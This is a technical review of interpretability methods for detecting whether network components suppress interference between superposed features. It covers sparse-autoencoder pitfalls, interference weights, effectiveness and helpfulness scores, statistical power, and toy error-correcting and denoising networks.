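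A jointly trained dictionary can reveal how feature directions change across a component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary in which a single encoder reads two activation vectors together and a single decoder reconstructs both. Each feature has one activation for the pair but a separate decoder direction for each vector, so the experimenter can compare the overlaps between features' directions before and after the component. The paper applies this design to pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including layers 12 and 16. One control pairs each activation with a copy that is doubled along the direction in which activations vary most. This control would also show how the interference measures respond to a change of scale without filtering.

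Effective interference does not distinguish true activations from false ones, so the experimenter also needs labels that do not come from the SAE, such as the language of a text. They can then average a feature's encoder readings separately over texts where the feature is present and texts where it is absent but an overlapping feature is active. They should take these readings before the SAE applies its threshold. If the threshold were 0.4, a false reading of 0.31 would count as zero both before and after the component, so a component that removed it would appear to have no effect.

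The next table shows why these readings are necessary, using two features with an overlap of 0.3. Both are present on 2.5 percent of inputs, with activations of 1. On another 7.5 percent, only one is present, with an activation of 1, and the other has a false activation of 0.3, which appears in the SAE's output as a real one.

| Component | π | M | Effective interference | Mean true reading | Mean false reading |
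|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.475 | 0.0143 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Removes false readings only | 0.025 | 1.000 | 0.0075 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Halves every activation | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.0036 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Silences each activation half the time | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.0036 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The perfect filter reduces effective interference by 47 percent, while the two components that only lower activity reduce it by 75 percent, so ranking by effective interference alone would put the filter last. Dividing by the reconstruction's squared length, as Costa and Tolooshams do for their totals, corrects for halving every activation but not for random silencing, which reduces co-activation more than each feature's own activity. The mean readings distinguish the filter from both components.

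### Errors that come from the dictionary

An SAE can split one feature into two that fire together. Suppose a feature is active on 20 percent of inputs at strength 1, and the SAE represents it with two features at strength 0.5 whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their effective interference is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0475, more than twice that of the second pair in the earlier example. There is no real interference here, because both copies represent the same feature. If the component's output caused only one of the two copies to fire, the measured interference would fall to zero.

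*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats a high cosine between decoder vectors as a sign of redundancy, but it could instead be read as interference between distinct features. The cosine alone is not enough to distinguish these interpretations. The experimenter can check whether the two features respond to the same texts, merge those that do, and repeat the measurement with a smaller dictionary.

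A feature can also be in the dictionary and never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that represented 22 planted features in eight dimensions. In a poorly trained SAE, every planted feature closely matched a decoder vector, but for 17 of the 22, the matching SAE feature never fired when the planted feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for two. Effective interference would be zero for every pair that included such a feature.

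Better training does not remove all of these cases. Two planted features can point in opposite directions, and a common way of scoring matches ignores the sign, so one decoder vector counts as a match for both features even though it can fire for only one. Bal also found that some SAEs understate how active their features are. In one SAE trained with a standard sparsity penalty, correcting the activations raised them by 22.5 percent. The conditional magnitude multiplies two activations, so it would be a third too low if the error were the same for every feature.

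Reconstruction error is a problem because a filter acts on weak signals, which a sparse dictionary is likely to omit. In the Pythia-160M experiments, the SAEs left 8.3 to 12.6 percent of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error vector roughly 29 to 35 percent as long as a typical activation measured from the centre of the data. A component could remove much cross-talk without changing the SAE's reconstruction. It could also appear to remove cross-talk that had only moved into the error. The experimenter should report the error in all three conditions and take readings from the full activation rather than the reconstruction.

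None of these studies compares activations before and after a single component in this way. A convincing comparison would repeat the measurement with several independently trained dictionaries and include, as controls, pairs of features that are equally active but barely overlap. A filter should reduce false readings mainly in the overlapping pairs, whereas a general fall in activity would reduce readings in both groups. Testing whether the reduction improves predictions requires separately measuring its effect on the loss.

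## Telling a component's effect on outputs from its effect on loss

A component can change a network's predictions without improving them. An experimenter therefore needs to measure both how far the predictions move when the component is removed and whether the loss rises or falls. Researchers at Anthropic have made both measurements on direct connections between two features, which are smaller than a component. They found that many connections, including large ones, do nothing useful. Their method could be adapted to test a component whose average effect on the loss is close to zero.

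### Virtual weights and interference weights

Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream along a direction d, and a later feature reads the stream along a direction w. Each unit of the first feature's activation then adds w · d to the second feature's reading. This number is called the virtual weight between them because it is not one of the network's parameters, and experimenters calculate it by multiplying matrices. It is the same product as the directional cross-talk between two SAE features, but a virtual weight can connect features in different layers, and the network may need the connection.

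Superposition distorts virtual weights. If feature A should activate feature B, and B's reading direction overlaps with feature C's, then A also gets a connection to C. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition and the unwanted connections interference weights. An interference weight exists even if its two features never occur, unlike cross-talk, which occurs only on inputs where a feature is active.

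Interference in a weight can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight, which the network would have if it had room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If the ideal weight is 0.8 and the observed weight is 1.0, the first definition counts 0.2 as interference, while the second counts none of the weight as interference if removing it raises the loss.

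The second definition also allows for overlap that helps. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that arrange correlated features so that interference reinforces the signal. Removing a connection that reliably reinforces the signal in this way could increase the loss.

### The toy model of 2025

Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a small network that compresses sparse features and then recovers them, using 100 features in 20 dimensions and a different random start for each copy. Such a network approximates a circuit in which every feature connects only to itself. The 100 connections from a feature to itself (the real weights) were clearly positive in both copies, while the other 9,900 (the interference weights) were unrelated between copies. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between copies, but the interference weights still did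 not.

Their second network was harder to analyse because it had to approximate a less regular circuit:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here x holds 128 input features, A is a fixed matrix of connections, and v is a constant of −0.1. The features fall into eight blocks of 16, and only a tenth of the possible connections within each block exist, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are real. The trained network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions. Some of its interference weights were larger than some real ones, so an experimenter could not separate the two by size.

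Removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss takes too much computation in a large model. Olah and colleagues compared scores that take less computation, based on a weight's size and on how active its two features are. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they recovered than by how many real weights they found. They describe all of this as preliminary and ask readers to treat it with low confidence.

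In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the second network but kept its compressing matrix fixed during training. They point out that removing one weight at a time misses the weights' joint effects. Their method instead learns a ranking of all the weights, so that keeping only the top-ranked ones gives a low loss however many are kept. Removing the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below that of the complete network, so at least some interference weights in the toy model jointly increase the loss.

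Other methods try to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Shi and colleagues note that one of these methods recovers known mechanisms in toy settings, but that nobody has tested whether it separates those mechanisms from a known interference component.

### A one-layer transformer with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation or biases, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

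They got features by training a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. They then calculated all 331,350,016 virtual weights between the tokens, the positions in the text, the 4,096 transcoder features and the logits, which is more than 100 times the number of parameters. Some weights run directly from a token to a logit or feature, some run from a feature to a logit, and others pass through an attention head or help determine where it attends. The expanded model computes exactly what the original does when it includes a term for the transcoder's error, which they did not score.

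Expanding the direct path from inputs to logits gives about 21 million virtual weights, but the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits have only about 2.1 million parameters. Training therefore could not have set each virtual weight separately.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. Turner and colleagues estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. Their estimate uses the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits:

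effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

The vector a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those additions when each token counts in proportion to its output probability p. For a weight w that feeds a single logit j from a source with activation s, this becomes

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can have little effect if it feeds an improbable token. Suppose a weight of 1 feeds a token whose probability is 0.0001, and a weight of 0.5 feeds a token whose probability is 0.2. When their sources are active at strength 1, the first weight's effectiveness is about 0.00005 nats and the second's is about 0.02 nats, so the smaller weight is 400 times as effective.

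Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for one that makes them worse. For a weight that feeds one logit, the exact formula is

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)]

where t is the token that actually comes next and 1(j = t) equals 1 if that token is j and 0 otherwise. Take the weight of 0.5 again. Removing it increases the loss by 0.418 nats when its token comes next and reduces it by 0.082 otherwise. If the token comes next 20 percent of the time, as the model predicts, the weight's helpfulness is 0.018. If it comes next only 10 percent of the time, the helpfulness is −0.032. The effectiveness is 0.02 in both cases, because it depends only on what the model predicts.

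### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit favours the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The effect on the prediction is small because other paths favour other tokens, which keeps the probability of "utions" low. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

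When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell in the ranking and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which is the more common continuation. This example does not depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

They attribute the weight to superposition because they see no reason for training to make it large if each virtual weight could be adjusted independently. The mathematics supports this. With everything else fixed, the average loss is a convex function of any weight that feeds a logit directly, so such a weight is never harmful to keep at its best value. A harmful weight must therefore be away from its best value, either because it shares dimensions with other weights or because training stopped too early. Training may have stopped too early for some of the weights, since the loss was still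 falling when it ended.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as in a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. Filtering by effectiveness removed the Arabic-script tokens but left some of the most harmful weights among the helpful ones.

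### How many weights help

Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on separate text, where the complete model's loss is 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. But even with the better ranking, performance degraded badly when only 1 percent of the weights were left, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

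Helpfulness takes more computation to measure, so it was estimated only for samples of weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive mean helpfulness, just under 40 percent had a negative mean, and 12.7 percent had no effect. Harmful weights were thus nearly as common as helpful ones, but they mattered much less, since the positive values added up to about 13 times the negative ones.

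A second sample of 1,111 weights included extra weights with very high or very low effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

An experimenter can use very high effectiveness as a sign that a connection is useful, but moderate effectiveness shows only that the connection changes the output. The moderate range is probably the one that matters for components that might suppress interference, since they should help only on certain inputs.

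### Two position signals that cancel

One transcoder feature in the same model responds strongly to newline tokens, mainly in blocks of code that declare variables or functions. Position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though it supplies the feature's largest positive input weights. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel.

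Turner and colleagues compared the two inputs at every position of 271 texts. The fitted line had a slope of −0.993, so an increase of 1 in one input went with a decrease of about 1 in the other, and r² was 0.912. The inputs mostly cancel, leaving a nearly constant bias that is at most about 30 percent of the input the feature needs to become active. The feature instead detects its newlines through attention, which supplies evidence that the text is code, and through strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which raise the amount of evidence needed for those tokens.

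A projection ratio would count this as strong cancellation, but that wouldn't show that the attention path exists to remove cross-talk, because the slope fits two explanations. The transformer has no bias parameters, so the two position inputs might together act as a bias. Alternatively, position might leak onto the newline feature through the direct path, and attention might remove the leak.

To test whether the attention path corrects a leak, an experimenter could replace the path's position input with its average. If the path was correcting a leak, the newline feature should respond wrongly at certain positions, and the loss should rise there. The experimenter should also replace both inputs with the average of their sum. If this changes nothing, the model needs only that average. Removing either path alone would make its input look important, because nothing would then offset the other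 input.

### Scores that miss successful suppression

Calculating effectiveness for every connection in a large model takes a lot of compute. A score that needs less compute multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether this score helps predict a feature's effect on the output. In one example, two features responded to the word "green", but only one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass when inhibited. The other was connected to features for colour codes.

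The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the model's answer. They scored the rank it gave the correct feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. The average was 0.446 with ordinary descriptions of the features and 0.355 with the highest-scoring downstream connections added, a modest improvement on a small sample.

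A more basic fault of this score for studying suppression is that a connection that succeeds in keeping a feature inactive scores zero, because the two features are never active together. A linear estimate of the connection's effect on the feature has the same problem. Turner and colleagues avoid it by recalculating the feature's activation without the connection.

Suppose a feature outputs its input when that input is above 0.4 and outputs zero otherwise. Interference would raise the input to 0.5, but an inhibitory connection subtracts 0.3 and keeps the feature inactive. A linear estimate assigns the connection no effect because the feature is off. Recalculating the output without the connection gives 0.5. Any score for a component that may suppress interference has to count these prevented activations.

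### From connections to components

Turner and colleagues scored individual connections. They did not test their two scores on whole attention heads, neurons or MLP blocks, but the definitions carry over easily. A component's effectiveness is the divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without it, and its helpfulness is how much ablating it increases loss on average. Ablating a component can change the output a lot, so calculating the divergence exactly is safer than using the Fisher estimate, which assumes small changes. Self-repair can distort both scores.

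Effectiveness helps to narrow down the possible causes of a mean helpfulness near zero. If effectiveness is also near zero on all inputs, the component makes no difference to the predictions. If effectiveness is clearly above zero, the component improves the predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others. In a well-calibrated model, where the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, the two scores would be equal because the expected increase in loss equals the divergence. A large gap between them is a reason to look at where the component helps and where it harms.

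A component that suppresses interference should help mainly where cross-talk is high and, like the pentagon's bias, may do slight harm elsewhere. Suppose it lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on the 4 percent of tokens with the most cross-talk and raises it by 0.002 nats on each of the others. Its average helpfulness is 0.04 × 0.05 − 0.96 × 0.002 = 0.00008 nats, which most experimenters would report as zero.

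The experimenter has to sort the tokens by their level of cross-talk without looking at the loss. They can do this by measuring false readings in the residual stream just before the component, for features that independent labels show are absent. Effective interference is an average over a dataset, so the experimenter can't use it to sort individual tokens, but they can use it to choose which pairs of features to watch.

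Tokens with much cross-talk also tend to have many active features, and their texts may be harder to predict. A component that does ordinary work for the task could therefore also help more on these tokens. The experimenter should compare them with tokens whose features are as numerous and as strong but overlap little. A suppressor should help much less on the comparison tokens.

Even a clear difference between the groups doesn't show that the component lowers the loss by removing cross-talk. A more direct check is to leave the component in place and add back only the false readings it removed. If the loss rises about as much as it does under ablation, most of the component's benefit comes from removing those readings. If the loss hardly rises, the component lowers the loss on those tokens in some other way.

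### How much text a small effect requires

A single connection typically helps on some tokens and harms on others, so Turner and colleagues averaged each sampled weight's effect over a billion tokens and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean. Even for weights that were clearly helpful overall, the average effect in many batches of 16,384 tokens had the opposite sign from the overall average, so an experiment on one such batch could easily get the sign wrong.

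If the loss change varies from token to token with standard deviation σ, and its true mean is μ, the 95 percent interval is roughly the measured mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n for n independent tokens. To have an 80 percent chance that the interval excludes zero, the experimenter needs about

n = 7.84 σ² / μ²

Halving the effect quadruples the amount of text. The next table applies the formula to the imaginary suppressor, with assumed standard deviations.

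| Tokens | Mean helpfulness (nats) | Standard deviation | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much cross-talk (4%) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 784 |
| Other (96%) | −0.002 | 0.05 | 4,900 |
| All | 0.00008 | 0.11 | 15 million |

Collecting 784 tokens with much cross-talk would take about 20,000 tokens of ordinary text. Sorting the tokens by cross-talk first therefore lets a short experiment detect an effect that would take millions of tokens to detect in the overall average. It also shows that the average combines two opposite effects.

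These figures are too low for real text because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If the loss changes of any two tokens in the same 1,000-token text have a correlation of 0.01, the experimenter needs about 11 times as many tokens. The experimenter can allow for this by averaging the loss changes within each text and calculating the interval from how much those averages vary between texts.

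Testing many components also produces more false positives. If none of 1,000 heads had any effect, about 50 of their 95% confidence intervals would still exclude zero. The experimenter should use a higher confidence level or check the selected heads on new text.

With enough text, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Turner and colleagues therefore also set a range of effects small enough to ignore. They call a weight practically zero only if the whole interval for its effect lies inside that range, and uncertain if the interval crosses the edge of the range. As one reference point, they divided the model's total improvement over random guessing, 4.94 nats, by the number of weights, which gives about 0.000000015 nats per weight. A component is much larger than a single connection, so its range should be wider, and the experimenter should choose it before measuring.

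The same rule applies to claims that a component has no effect on the loss. An interval of −0.01 to 0.01 nats includes zero, but it also includes the imaginary suppressor's average benefit and a benefit 100 times as large.

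## Toy models whose only task is to remove interference

A test for suppression can give wrong answers on a language model without anyone noticing. In a toy model with planted features, the experimenter can check the test by calculating exactly how much of a reading is true signal and how much is cross-talk. The simplest models for this check do little except recover overlapping features.

### The 2022 toy model as a filter

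The network that Elhage and colleagues trained compresses *n* features into *m* numbers and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature *i*. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Written out for one feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The term with xᵢ is the true signal, and the sum over the other features is the cross-talk. Only the bias and the ReLU act after the two are added, so by construction they are the parts that suppress the cross-talk.

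In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. The ReLU alone then removes the false reading as long as only one feature is active.

The pentagon also needs the bias. To remove the leak between neighbours completely and still return a fully active feature as 1, the network would need arrows with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45. A feature at strength 0.5 would then come out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 would come out as 0. The trained networks' bias was only slightly negative, which suggests that training left some leakage in order to preserve more of the weak features.

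Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It never used superposition, regardless of the data, and represented only the *m* most important features. Deleting the ReLU from a trained network will therefore bring back cross-talk, but retraining the network without it will produce none.

If the model has a dimension for every feature, WᵀW can copy the input. The ReLU then changes nothing, because the features are never negative.

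A positive bias can also lower the loss without suppressing interference. When the network leaves out a feature, Wᵢ is zero and the output for that feature is constant, so the loss is lowest when the bias equals the feature's average value. For a feature that is active 5 percent of the time, that is 0.025. The biases can therefore include some that filter interference and some that don't, and a good test should distinguish them.

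### What a linear component could achieve

The lower bound on overlap that the pentagon meets also limits what a linear component could achieve. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that it holds for every linear readout that returns true readings at full strength. They express it as the average squared false reading that one fully active feature causes on another:

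(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For the pentagon, this average is 0.375. A component that lowers it further while keeping the true readings at 1 must be nonlinear.

Borobia and colleagues found that even random directions come within 0.05 percent of the bound, so being close to it is not a sign of good design. They also give an extreme example in which several features share the same direction. Such a set can meet the bound exactly, yet no readout could tell which of those features is active. Any claim that a network keeps interference low therefore needs a comparison with the same number of random directions in the same dimension.

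### Why computing over several layers needs correction

The 2022 toy model compresses and recovers features only once. A deeper network has to compute new features from overlapping old ones and pass the results on. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network could do this when each feature is either present or absent and at most *s* are active at a time.

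Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that can compute the logical AND of many pairs of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. But the layer's inputs already contain small errors, and it adds cross-talk of its own. They warn that the error could grow exponentially if such layers were stacked directly. For example, if the error tripled in each layer, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and an absent feature would look present.

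*Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a similar process in networks that hold many small circuits at once. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leak returns to the active circuits as noise in the next layer.

To stop the growth, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It works as follows:

1. The layer reads every feature along its old direction, including any error.
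2. It adds each reading, with a random sign, to a random set of about √(m/s) neurons, where *m* is now the width of the network.
3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. The next layer recovers a feature by averaging over that feature's neurons, after undoing the signs.

The rounding does the suppressing. Between 0 and 1, for instance, the neuron computes

3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

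This function stays at 0 up to an input of 1/3, rises to 1 at 2/3, and stays there, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3. The layer still introduces some cross-talk, because the features' new sets of neurons also overlap. But the new error is about √(s/m), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the old error, as long as the old error was within the tolerance. Each correction layer therefore resets the error before it can build up.

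### Conditions on sparsity and width

The rounding fails if many small errors add up to more than 1/3 on one neuron. In a network of width 4,096 with 8,192 features in random directions, four of them active, the reading of an absent feature is typically off by √(4/4,096) = 0.031. Each feature goes to 32 neurons, so each neuron adds up 64 readings, and their errors combine to about 0.031 × √64 = 0.25. If the totals follow a normal distribution, 18 percent of neurons are off by more than 1/3. The table repeats this rough calculation for other networks.

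| Width | Features | Active features | Typical error on a neuron | Neurons outside the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 4 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 16 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 65,536 | 131,072 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.8% |

The rounding becomes less reliable when more features are active or when there are more features per neuron. Widening the network while keeping the same number of features per neuron makes it more reliable. A few neurons that round incorrectly do limited harm, since each feature's reading is an average over many neurons.

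Rounding also fails if three or more active features share a neuron and their total is above 2 or below −2. The expected number of such neurons is about s^1.5/√m. To keep it below about one, *s* has to stay below the cube root of the width *m*, which is 16 for a width of 4,096.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a whole network computing with n features of which s are active at once, a width of about n^(2/3) × s² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the network has two layers for each step of the computation. With a million features, this width is 10,000 × s². With ten active features it reaches a million, the same as the number of features, so there is no saving.

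These guarantees apply to one construction as networks become very large. They show that correction layers are enough for a network to compute in superposition over many layers, and that one obvious design without them may fail. They do not show that every trained network needs such layers, since a language model might compute only a few steps in superposition, or arrange its features so that the errors that matter stay small.

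### A network trained to denoise

Hänni and colleagues set the weights of their correction layer by hand. Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author, later trained a small network to see whether it would learn to manage interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used this denoising network to check their exponent.

Its input is a list with one number per feature. Two features are set to 1 and the rest to 0, and every number then receives a little Gaussian noise. The target is the clean list, so the network has to round each number to 0 or 1. On the way, it has to pass everything through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features:

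features → hidden neurons → tanh³ → features

The features do not overlap in the input. Cross-talk arises because they have to share the hidden neurons.

The function tanh³, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, turns an input of 0.1 into 0.001 but an input of 1.5 into 0.74, so it almost erases weak signals and keeps much of the strong ones. Vaintrob chose it and left out the biases because both choices make the network easier to analyse mathematically.

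Squared error would not work as the training loss. Suppose a network has 3,072 features, two of them active, and 1,024 hidden neurons, so that 3,070 of the target values are 0. A network that always outputs zero misses both active features, for a squared error of 2. A linear readout with random directions would recover both features approximately but leave a false reading of about 0.044 on each of the others, and the squares of these readings add up to about 6. Training would therefore favour the network that always outputs zero, although it would be useless to any later layer.

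Vaintrob rebalanced the loss to discourage this. One way is to average the error separately over active and inactive features, then add the two averages. An output of all zeros would then have a loss of 1, and the linear readout would have a loss of about 0.003.

The choice of loss can matter as much in other toy models. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and compared squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. With squared error, even the best linear readout of the learned directions had 19 to 32 times as much cross-talk as the theoretical minimum. With the fourth power, it was within about 0.02 percent of the minimum. An experimenter who finds no filter in a toy model should therefore check whether the loss rewarded learning one.

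### Trained weights with and without superposition

Vaintrob compared two trained denoising networks with the same total number of weights. One had more hidden neurons than features, and the other had three times as many features as neurons.

Without superposition, the weights took only five distinct values, apart from small numerical errors. This fits a simple solution in which each neuron handles at most one feature. With superposition, the weights still formed clusters, but the values within each cluster were spread out and looked almost random. In a smaller network, the weights into the hidden layer were either close to zero or had a size of about 1.5, so each feature connected to only some of the neurons.

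The pattern of connections also looked random, and random patterns explained the trained networks well. The trained solution therefore resembles the correction layer that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand, where each feature writes to a random set of neurons. This evidence is encouraging but informal, and it comes from an architecture that was chosen to suit the theory.

Vaintrob attributes the spread to unavoidable overlap among the features. Some pairs share more neurons than others, and each weight adjusts to its own mix of overlaps. The spread is thus a sign of superposition but weak evidence of suppression, since a network could have irregular overlaps without suppressing the interference they cause.

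The network without superposition still has to remove noise as part of its task, because the experimenter adds noise to its input. A test that gives a positive result for both networks may be detecting noise removal in general. To isolate interference, the experimenter also needs versions of both networks trained without input noise.

### A calibration run

Before using a suppression test on a language model, an experimenter can measure how often the test is right on planted cases. The table lists a minimum set of these cases.

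| Features and dimensions | Input noise | Component | Does it suppress interference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | No | Threshold | Yes |
| More features than dimensions | No | Multiplies everything by 0.4 | No |
| More features than dimensions | No | Writes the same vector every time | No |
| One dimension per feature | No | Threshold | No, there is no cross-talk |
| One dimension per feature | Yes | Threshold | No, it removes only input noise |

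The component should add its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer. In the denoising network, everything has to pass through the hidden layer, so removing that layer destroys the true signal as well as the cross-talk.

The experimenter should train the first case with several ratios of features to dimensions, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, and keep other settings fixed. For each network, they can calculate the average false and true readings with and without the component. The test's score should track the amount of cross-talk removed rather than the number of features or the size of the component's output.

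Training can also fail. Elhage and colleagues had to fit their two-dimensional networks several times and keep the best result. A negative test result is correct if the network never learned to filter, so the experimenter should confirm that each planted filter works before counting it as a filter.

Experimenters have to fix the cutoff for a positive result before the run, and whoever applies the test should not know which components are filters. The hit rate is the share of real filters that the test identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other components that it wrongly calls filters. Both rates are necessary because filters may be rare. Suppose a test has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and 20 of a language model's 1,000 components are filters. The test would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 other components, so only about 16 percent of its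 positive results would be right.

Small runs cannot rule out false alarms. If a test raises none on 50 components that do not suppress anything, its false-alarm rate could still be about 6 percent. That rate would produce about 59 false alarms on the remaining 980 components of the same model. The experimenter should also report the rate separately for each kind of component, because a test that never raises a false alarm for a fixed vector may always raise one for scaling.

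The experiment should be run twice, once with the planted directions and once with estimated ones. Only the second run resembles what will happen in a language model, and the difference between the two shows how many mistakes come from the estimates. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same idea to SAEs by training them on artificial activations with planted features and checking whether common quality scores match the SAEs' true quality. One of its measures pairs each SAE feature with the planted feature it tracks best and scores how well it detects when that planted feature is present. The same score would show whether an SAE is accurate enough to label readings as true or false.

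An untrained network is another useful control, because a suppression test that gives a positive result on one is responding to the architecture or the measurement method. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 decoder matrices from published SAEs and a language model's MLP layers, and all had more cross-talk than random directions under the best linear readout. The excess ranged from 0.6 to 20 percent. SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7 percent of the theoretical minimum, so the excess in the trained model's SAEs probably reflects what that model had learned.

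### What may not transfer to language models

A good score on these networks may not carry over to other networks, partly because the features in the correction layer and the denoising network are either 0 or 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 would erase a real feature at strength 0.3. Borobia and colleagues prove more generally that if active features can be arbitrarily weak, no threshold on a linear reading can separate every case where a feature is present from every case where it is absent. The calibration should therefore include features of varying strength, as in the 2022 toy model.

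Planted features also tend to occur independently, whereas a text about Paris is more likely than most to mention France. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more realistic data. Its standard model has 16,384 planted features, with correlations between them and some much more common than others. About two thirds belong to hierarchies of broad and narrow features. On this data, one type of SAE improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the planted features, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the estimated directions are right.

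The activation function may matter too. Because tanh³ is almost flat around zero, the denoising network would suppress weak signals in its hidden layer even before training. Current language models mostly use smooth variants of the ReLU, which are not flat around zero. Vaintrob also trained a version with a more standard loss and GELU, one of these variants. Its clusters of weights were less regular, and some weights depended on one another. He expects the main behavior to be similar, but the mathematical analysis applies less neatly.

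Shallow networks may not show the errors that error correction is meant to remove. In Linda's analysis, the largest errors first appear in the second layer, because interference has to leak into the inactive circuits before it can leak back. A network that compresses and recovers its features only once never reaches that stage. To extend the calibration, the experimenter can stack several computing layers, with and without a filter between them, and measure the false readings after each layer. A working test should detect the filter at the depth where the errors would otherwise start to grow.

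## Toy models that separate computing from removing interference

The denoising network and the 2022 toy model mostly recover features. Components of larger networks also compute new ones, and a negative weight can help with either task. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for image classifiers. A feature that detects bananas should stay inactive when the image shows a duck's bill, so the network may need an earlier feature to inhibit it. Or the network may need inhibition only because the banana feature overlaps with unrelated ones. To classify an inhibitory connection, an experimenter must find out whether the network would still need it if no features overlapped.

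### Inhibition in an absolute-value network

Hamblin and colleagues first studied small networks in which they knew the answer. They trained them to output the absolute values of six features, a task that Elhage and colleagues had used in 2022. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each feature needs two hidden neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Six features therefore need 12 hidden neurons, and none of them has to inhibit anything. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons on sparse inputs, and kept the best of 1,000 training runs for each width.

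They then activated one feature at a time and calculated each hidden neuron's contribution to each output, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. An output's excitation is the sum of the positive contributions, and its inhibition is the sum of the negative ones. With 12 neurons, each feature excited its own output and had no effect on the other five. As the hidden layer narrowed, features increasingly both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output, so the narrow networks still performed well on these inputs. The 12-neuron network computes the same function without any inhibition between unrelated features, so the inhibition in the narrower networks must come from sharing neurons.

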